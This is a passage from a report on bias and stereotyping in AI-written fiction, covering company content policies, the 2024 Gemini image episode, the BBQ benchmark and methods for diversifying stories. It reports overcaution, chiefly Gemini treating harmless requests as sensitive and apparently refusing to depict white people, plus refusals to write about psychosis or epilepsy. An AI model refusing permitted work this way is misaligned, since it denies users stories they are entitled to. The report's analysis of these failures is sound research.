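OpenAI forbids language that demeans a protected group but has no general ban on stereotypes, so whether it allows a joke about a Scot counting raisins depends on whether the joke demeans Scots. Corvi and colleagues distinguished stereotyping from demeaning, and an affectionate story could arguably stereotype Scots without demeaning them. Google's guidelines probably allow the joke too, since it doesn't dehumanize anyone.

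If the baker is Jewish instead, the same sentences repeat an antisemitic stereotype with a far worse history. None of these rules covers this difference between identical jokes. They leave room for judgment, so a model can take the history into account, but different models, or the same model on different days, could then give different answers. A ban on all ethnic humor would be more consistent, but it would also block comedians who joke about their own lives, as some comedians in the 2023 workshops found.

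A model usually can't check who is asking. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining everyone who might send the same message and choosing the response that works best for them overall. Most people who ask for the raisin story probably want a harmless laugh, so Claude should probably write it. A request for twenty jokes about greedy Jews, with no characters or plot, would come from a different mix of people.

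A good comic writer would also give this particular man a reason to count raisins. His father might have gone bankrupt buying dried fruit, and his English apprentice might be even stingier. The rules don't require these improvements, but OpenAI encourages its models to avoid "the safest or most predictable option" in creative work, and the predictable option here is the stereotype.

### A story about a nurse

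The third request is for "a story about a nurse". It contains nothing offensive and mentions no trait, so the rules on hate and sensitive themes don't apply. The model still has to decide whether the nurse is a man, is over fifty or takes medication for bipolar disorder.

OpenAI's example about a nurse concerns advice, where avoiding assumptions is easier than in fiction. When a user asks what questions to put to their nurse before a procedure, the model should write "your nurse" rather than "her", because the user hasn't mentioned the nurse's gender. Advice can leave gender open indefinitely. A story can too, but a nurse who never gets a name, a pronoun or a past will be a dull character.

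OpenAI's fairness rule doesn't help much either. In its example, a student called Maria must get the same score as a student called Mike for the same proof. The rule concerns helping users make decisions, so it doesn't address repeatedly making Maria the struggling student in stories, as the models that Shieh and colleagues tested did.

No rule about single stories could fully solve this problem, because a skewed default shows only across many stories. Suppose that one nurse in eight is a man, roughly the American proportion, and that a model chooses each nurse's sex independently at that rate. Then

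*chance of no male nurse in n stories = (7/8)ⁿ*.

If one in eight nurses in a model's stories were male, and each story had one nurse, the chance of seeing only female nurses would be about 26 percent in ten stories and less than two in a million in a hundred. A user who reads ten stories with only female nurses has therefore learned little, but a developer who reads a hundred has found a strong bias. The developer would still have to decide whether one in eight is the right standard, and none of the three companies has published a standard for fictional characters.

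Two of the companies do consider what happens when a model repeats the same behavior. OpenAI tells its models not to avoid topics in a way that, "if repeated at scale", might exclude some viewpoints from public life. This could cover a model that always refuses to write about psychosis, but it doesn't cover who appears in the stories it does write. Askell and colleagues go further and want Claude to think of a response as a policy for many similar requests. They point out that because copies of a model make the same mistakes, those mistakes add up. This applies well to the nurse, although they don't discuss fictional characters specifically.

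A model has no access to the nurses it wrote in other conversations, so to follow this advice it would have to choose at random, or its developer would have to train it to vary its choices.

### When Gemini varied the wrong people

In February 2024, Google stated a clear policy on unspecified traits while apologizing for applying it badly. Three weeks earlier, it had enabled Gemini to create images of people. Users soon complained about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about apparent refusals to show white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google then stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

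Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* how Google had wanted Gemini to handle requests for pictures of people. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Raghavan blamed Gemini's failures on two errors. Google had tuned it to show a range of people without accounting for requests that clearly shouldn't get one, and the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, treating harmless requests as sensitive.

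These errors fit the complaints well, although the explanation comes from the company at fault and includes few technical details. The correction required the system to recognize when context implied a person's race, which it could not do reliably. For example, "a German soldier in 1943" does not specify a race, but the date and the uniform make some answers far more plausible than others.

Some historical cases are less clear, however. A story about a nurse in the Crimean War would most likely feature a white British woman, but Mary Seacole, a Jamaican woman of mixed race, also cared for soldiers there. A model would be unfair to her if it never wrote about anyone like her, but it would misrepresent the war if it made half the nurses Jamaican. Raghavan's policy covers the clear cases at either extreme and leaves stories like this to judgment.

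The episode also concerned pictures, which have to show a person's skin. A story can leave ethnicity unstated, so the same overcorrection could be harder to notice in fiction. Overcorrection would be easier to notice if a model gave many characters disabilities that never affected the plot.

### Pressure from the American government

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, used the Gemini images as an example, citing an AI model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It asks for historical accuracy and tells developers not to intentionally build ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

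For invented characters, the order's demands give companies a reason to be wary of correcting a skewed default, but little reason to look for one. If a developer secretly instructed a model to vary the ethnicity of its nurses, an official could call that a hidden ideological judgment. Publishing the instruction would be a partial defense, since users could see it. But if the model made every nurse a young white woman because that pattern was in its training text, the developer could reply that nobody had intended it.

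### What the business can change

Many people use these models through another company's product, such as a bedtime-story app. OpenAI gives these businesses "broad latitude" to restrict what the model writes, but they can't override its root rules. Businesses can therefore make fiction milder than OpenAI's defaults more easily than they can make it harsher. A bedtime-story app can forbid any mention of illness, but a publisher of adult crime novels can't switch off the rule against slurs. Askell and colleagues likewise let businesses adjust and restrict Claude's behavior within Anthropic's limits.

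OpenAI expects competition to discourage apps from imposing excessive restrictions. That may work when many customers dislike a rule, but it does little for a mother who wants a bedtime story about a girl with epilepsy like her daughter's. If one family in a hundred makes such a request, the app loses almost nothing by refusing. OpenAI also tells its models not to apply a business's instructions in a way that quietly misleads the user, unless the business has marked those instructions as confidential. The app should at least tell the mother that it can't write about epilepsy, instead of giving her a story that leaves it out.

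### What developers test before release

Developers report some of their safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, include results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In one scene, a grandfather and his grandson try to book a ride with an app, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The scene doesn't give the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". Other versions add a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype.

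Alicia Parrish and colleagues, who published the benchmark in 2022, measure bias as

*s = 2 × (answers that match the stereotype ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1*,

which runs from −1 to 1. For scenes without enough information, they multiply *s* by the share of questions that the model got wrong. If a model correctly chooses "unknown" 98 times out of 100 and follows the stereotype in the other two cases, *s* is 1 but the final score is only 0.02.

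A good score on BBQ shows that a model can avoid guessing, such as by answering "unknown" when asked who struggled with the phone. But a model writing a story about booking a ride has to decide which character struggles. This helps explain why the models in StereoTales could do very well on tests of stereotyping and still write stereotypes. BBQ covers disability, age, poverty and sexual orientation, so it includes more of the traits in this report than most audits of names and pronouns do.

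OpenAI has also tested stories, but to see whether they change with the user's name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared the answers given to users with different names, such as Ashley and Anthony. Harmful stereotypes were rare overall, but requests for stories were among the tasks most likely to produce them. This comparison could miss a stereotype that appears in both users' stories, such as a grandmother who can't use her phone.

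*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's own rules. Such tests can show whether a model moralizes or rewrites a user's text without permission. They are less suited to finding a skewed cast of characters, because no rule covers this. To find one, a developer could request "a story about a nurse" a thousand times before each release and publish the nurses' ages, sexes and health, and how many needed rescuing.

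## Attempts to correct generated portrayals

Suppose a developer has a model write 100 stories about a man with schizophrenia. He turns violent in 50 of them and is a saint in 30. In 10, his illness disappears from the story after the first line, and in the last 10 he is an unremarkable man with a job and some trouble with his medication. The developer adds a rule that characters with schizophrenia must never be violent. If the other three kinds of story replace the violent ones in their existing proportions, the next 100 stories will contain roughly 60 saints, 20 men whose illness disappears and 20 unremarkable men.

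The chance that two stories picked at random are of the same kind gives a simple measure of how alike they are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use this measure to compare models with people. It is

*C = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²*,

where each *p* is the share of one kind, and 1 ÷ *C* is the equivalent number of equally common kinds. *C* is 0.36 for the original stories, equivalent to 2.8 kinds, and 0.44 for the corrected ones, equivalent to 2.3. The rule removed the most harmful stories, which is a real improvement, but it made the rest more alike.

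A rule that the man must always have a job would exclude everyone who lost a job because of the illness or never found one. A reader in that situation could read all 100 stories without meeting anyone like them. A rule that applies to every story can't create the differences between stories needed to show varied lives.

No single story can be representative. If a quarter of people with schizophrenia had jobs, a story about one man with schizophrenia couldn't reflect that rate, because he would either have a job or not. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an invented character has no true identity for a model to get wrong, so only the pattern across many stories can be skewed. This argument concerns who appears, not how a story treats them, so a critic can still fault a single story in which the diagnosis is the only explanation for a murder.

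Models are bad at varying their stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), researchers asked four recent models for a story 20,000 times in total, giving no further details. Two-thirds of the stories contained a lighthouse, a keeper, or a character called Elias. More than half of Claude's were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

### Instructions and explanations

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. Le Jeune and colleagues tested two such sentences on 3,555 of their story prompts with all 23 models, then counted the trait associations that appeared in at least two models.

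| Added instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Focus on fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| Be unbiased and don't rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Asking for fairness made no measurable difference. Forbidding stereotypes clearly reduced the total number of associations, but the drop in harmful ones was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Thirty harmful associations disappeared and 17 new ones appeared. The new ones are probably not a side effect of forbidding stereotypes, because 17 also appeared and 17 disappeared when the prompt asked for fairness, which had no overall effect.

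The test counted associations and did not rate the stories, so a model could lower the count by mentioning fewer traits without making any character less stereotypical.

*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* describes a more elaborate method. Dimgba and colleagues asked three models from 2024 to write stories about people in each of 25 occupational groups, 24 stories at a time. They counted the characters' genders and ethnicities, showed the model the counts and asked it to explain the imbalance. Then they included the explanation in a prompt for 24 new stories with "an equal and balanced proportion" of each demographic group. For comparison, they tried asking for balance without including an explanation.

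The table gives the percentage of occupational groups that had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Original prompt | Request for balance | Request plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 64 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 84 | 68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40 | 44 | 32 |

The explanations helped Claude, but Llama did better without them, and GPT-4 Turbo became less balanced. The gender gap was small from the start, so there was little to correct.

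Ethnicity was more uneven, with too many Asian characters and too few African and Hispanic ones by the standard of equal shares. Dimgba and colleagues measured the imbalance as

*distance = ½ × (|o₁ − t₁| + |o₂ − t₂| + |o₃ − t₃| + |o₄ − t₄|)*,

where each *o* is a group's observed share and each *t* is its target of 25 percent. The result is the share of characters who would have to change group to reach the target. For GPT-4 Turbo it fell from 23.5 to 20.3 percent, or from 5.6 to 4.9 characters in a batch of 24. The balance of men and women within each ethnic group improved more in the other two models. Claude's most overrepresented combination had 1.8 times its equal share after the plain request for balance and 1.3 times after the explanation.

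Part of that improvement may come from the final prompt's wording rather than from explanations. The prompt asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", a phrase the plain request lacked. The explanation may work mainly as a detailed reminder, since it is generated text and need not describe what caused the imbalance. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, described its uneven cast as a deliberate attempt at diversity.

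Dimgba and colleagues also found that Claude's original stories often described Asian characters with words such as "patient" and "explained", while the corrected stories more often used "led" and "optimized". The change suggests more authority, but not necessarily fuller characterization. The researchers rated the stories' coherence themselves and gave almost all of them full marks. But the model had to write 24 stories at once and produced only one to three sentences for each, too few to show whether the correction would damage a longer story's plot.

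Balance is also much easier to achieve when a model writes stories in batches, because it can refer back to the earlier characters. A user who asks for one story doesn't get this benefit.

### Choosing how often a trait appears

A program outside the model can vary characters' traits across separate conversations. Before each story, it would choose the character's unspecified traits at random and add them to the prompt. To respect the author's request, it would have to keep any traits the author had specified or clearly implied. Google's image generator failed to do this when users asked for Vikings.

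The program also needs a rate at which to draw each trait. Zheng and colleagues asked six leading models to create an American chief executive 30 times each, and between 77 and 100 percent of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33 percent of real American chief executives and about half of the population. For stories set in the present, Zheng and colleagues prefer to match the population. They argue that workforce figures reflect past discrimination, so matching those figures requires a special reason, such as simulating a real workforce.

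They are more skeptical of giving every category an equal share, because the result depends on how someone draws the categories. If the categories were no mental illness, depression and schizophrenia, equal shares would give a third of nurses schizophrenia, and splitting schizophrenia into two diagnoses would raise that to half. In a test covering race, religion and sexual orientation, switching from population shares to equal shares when scoring the same stories changed a model's score for a given role and country by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

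Matching population shares has a drawback for rare traits. If one adult in 200 had schizophrenia, a model that matched this figure would write one baker with schizophrenia in 200 stories, and he alone would represent everyone with the condition. A developer could set a higher minimum share, but would then have to justify which groups get a minimum and how large it should be.

Even when the right share of characters have a trait, they can all be portrayed the same way, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a program that checks each name a model proposes and rejects overused ones. Across 20 models and 44,782 stories, the program cut the repetition of names by 95 percent, but when the prompts gave the models nothing specific to write about, the plots converged just as before. Similarly, a program that assigned schizophrenia to ten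 of every hundred bakers could still produce ten characters who are all portrayed as saints.

To change the portrayal, the program would have to randomly select more than a diagnosis. It could also select the man's temper, who knows about his illness, and who solves the problem in the plot. If it selected every character's faults from the same list, it would assign violence to characters with schizophrenia no more often than to others. The model could still add stereotypes when it turned these choices into a story, and none of the studies described here tested such a method on stigmatized traits.

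### Getting more varied stories from a model

Other methods try to make a model's stories vary without specifying how. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, first explain why variety is lost. People who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that the more typical answer tended to score higher for helpfulness. If several answers are otherwise equally good, training on such ratings gives

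*new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α ÷ β*.

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", α is the strength of the preference for typical text, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behavior. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so common answers become more common. The formula describes individual answers, so applying it to the four original kinds of schizophrenia story gives only a rough idea of the effect. With γ at 2, violent stories would rise from 50 to 69 in 100, and stories about unremarkable men would fall from 10 to 3.

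One proposed remedy is to ask a model for several answers at once instead of one, each with an estimated probability. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary requests did. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for many answers at once without them worked about as well on questions with many possible answers.

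The method has a more serious limit for portrayals because it is meant to recover the variety the model had before post-training, which includes whatever stereotypes were in its training text. In the example, it would bring back some of the unremarkable men, but half the stories would still be violent.

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, raises the same problem. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to surveys and programming tasks, and the variety in the models' answers moved toward the human level, whether it had started too low or too high. The study did not test fiction, but a model that perfectly matched human films about mental illness would also portray mentally ill characters as violent as often as those films do.

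Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, collect stories for each prompt from several models and keep a set that differ from one another. They then train a model on these stories, adding random numbers to its internal representation of certain markers in the prompt. The model learns to associate different numbers with different stories, so new numbers later produce a new story.

One study tested two small models on 100 prompts from an online writing forum, with 30 stories per prompt. Variety was calculated as 100 percent minus the average similarity in meaning between stories for the same prompt. Two language models rated quality from 0 to 100.

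| Method | Qwen variety | Qwen quality | Llama variety | Llama quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 30.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026), training that rewarded variety in genre, tone, style and names increased the diversity of stories by more than 9 percent on average compared with other methods, while preserving quality.

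However, these measures are a poor guide to how stories portray people with stigmatized traits. Two stories about a violent man with schizophrenia would count as varied if one were set in a bakery and the other on a spaceship. The quality ratings are also uncertain. Language models may favor generated prose, and *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have no agreed standard for literary quality.

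Showing models earlier stories did little to make new ones more varied in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026). The researchers gave models all the previous stories, including those by other models, and asked for one as different as possible. The new stories repeated each other somewhat less but remained much more similar to one another than to human stories.

### Asking the author

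A model could ask the user instead of guessing, for example about whether a character's illness should matter to the plot. This respects the request better than a hidden rule does, because the user makes the decision. But someone who wants a quick bedtime story may not want to answer questions, and a long list of them would make the model tiresome to use.

The author has less to do if the model offers alternatives. It could propose three one-sentence premises, in which the baker hides his diagnosis from the owner, competes with his sister for the business, or ruins a wedding cake and blames the oven. Dimgba and colleagues found that stories get much shorter when a model writes many at once, so premises are better than complete drafts.

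Neither approach guarantees better portrayals. Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred familiar text. If authors share that preference, many will pick the most familiar premise, and the old pattern could return across thousands of authors, though the characters would at least reflect people's choices. A developer could preserve some variety by offering different premises to different authors. None of these studies measured what authors would choose.

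### Comments on a draft

A model can also comment on a story after writing it, somewhat as a sensitivity reader would. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) compared such comments with those of disabled people. Ableist language treats disabled people as inferior, often without insults.

In one study, researchers had GPT-4o write seven stories of five to eight sentences, each about a person with a different kind of disability doing a job or a task. They regenerated each story until at least two of three people with that disability agreed that it was ableist. Then 110 disabled people marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested corrections. The researchers merged these comments into one set per story, using GPT-4o to draft summaries that they edited by hand. GPT-4o also wrote its own set of comments on each story.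 Just over 100 other disabled people rated both sets, believing that AI had written them.

On average, participants agreed with 72.3 percent of the judgments in each set. Overall, 43.9 percent preferred GPT-4o's set, 23.4 percent preferred the human one, and the rest had no preference. Participants liked GPT-4o's clear and consistent format. The human comments usually scored slightly higher for finding ableist phrases, and GPT-4o's for correcting them.

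This doesn't show that GPT-4o is better than a human sensitivity reader. The human set combined many people's comments, which could explain why participants found it wordy and inconsistent. The researchers selected stories that contained ableism and told GPT-4o to mark every instance, so the test didn't measure how often it would object to a story without ableism. One participant changed their mind about a story after reading the comments, perhaps because they learned something, or perhaps only because the explanation sounded confident.

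A correction can change a story's wording without changing how it portrays a character. In a story about Emma, an autistic software engineer, GPT-4o changed her "exceptional focus and pattern-recognition skills" to "keen focus and problem-solving skills", which tones down a stereotype but leaves her role the same. In the original, her impressed colleagues gathered to learn from her. In the human correction, they were glad that she had fixed the problem, and she offered to teach them how, so she acts on her own initiative and her colleagues no longer admire her from a distance.

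Participants also complained of excessive editing. A deaf participant objected that removing a mention of deafness had weakened the story. A participant with a mental health condition said that diluting the language "reduces the struggle of the people going through it". Automatically rewriting drafts in a second pass could therefore replace stereotypes with portrayals that omit the trait or soften it too much. Participants wanted several suggested corrections to choose from, an acknowledgment that judgments of ableism are subjective, and more respect for the author's intent.

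Older software can show authors patterns in their writing without suggesting changes. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) describes DramatVis Personae, a writing tool that displays when each character appears and which adjectives describe them. In a version of *Sleeping Beauty*, it shows that the prince is mentioned more often than the princess. Writers label the characters themselves and can add their own categories, so a novelist could compare characters with and without a mental illness. Audits based on names and pronouns can't make that comparison.

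The tool leaves every decision to the author, who may have good reasons for an imbalance. Mentions and adjectives don't show which characters make the choices in a story, though. The baker could appear on every page and still do whatever his sister tells him. The display would be more useful if it also showed who solves the main problem, which *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* recorded for older characters.

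### Judgments by people who have the trait

People with schizophrenia could also rate a model's stories before its release, and developers could use the ratings to choose between corrections. This is the most direct way to learn whether a correction improves a portrayal, but the ratings need careful handling.

The participants who marked phrases for Smith and colleagues often disagreed. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about intellectual disability. For two of the seven stories, no more than half of the participants considered the story ableist overall, even though the researchers had selected it for ableism. Some participants thought that only autistic people should judge writing about autism. Another considered the project unnecessary, saying that disabled people are more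 resilient than the researchers assumed.

Averaging such ratings would hide the disagreement. Training a model on the averages could also cause harm, because the highest-rated stories might be the ones that gave nobody a reason to object. A developer would learn more from why readers disagreed, such as one finding a relapse frightening and another recognizing it from experience.

The choice of readers also matters. The study's mental health survey was open to people with any mental health condition, so someone with mild anxiety could have judged a story about psychosis. Participants also had at least a bachelor's degree and some training or coursework in diversity or disability. People who had left school early or spent years in hospital might have objected to different things.

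Most importantly, evaluators need to read stories in groups. If they rate stories one at a time, a lazy or dishonest baker with schizophrenia may look like an insult every time, and the developer will end up with a rule against such characters. Evaluators who read ten stories together could judge whether the model also writes other kinds of characters with schizophrenia. Other readers could rate how much they enjoyed the same ten stories, as in the experiment proposed for sensitivity reading. A correction that made every baker considerate and every story dull would then rate poorly for both variety and enjoyment.
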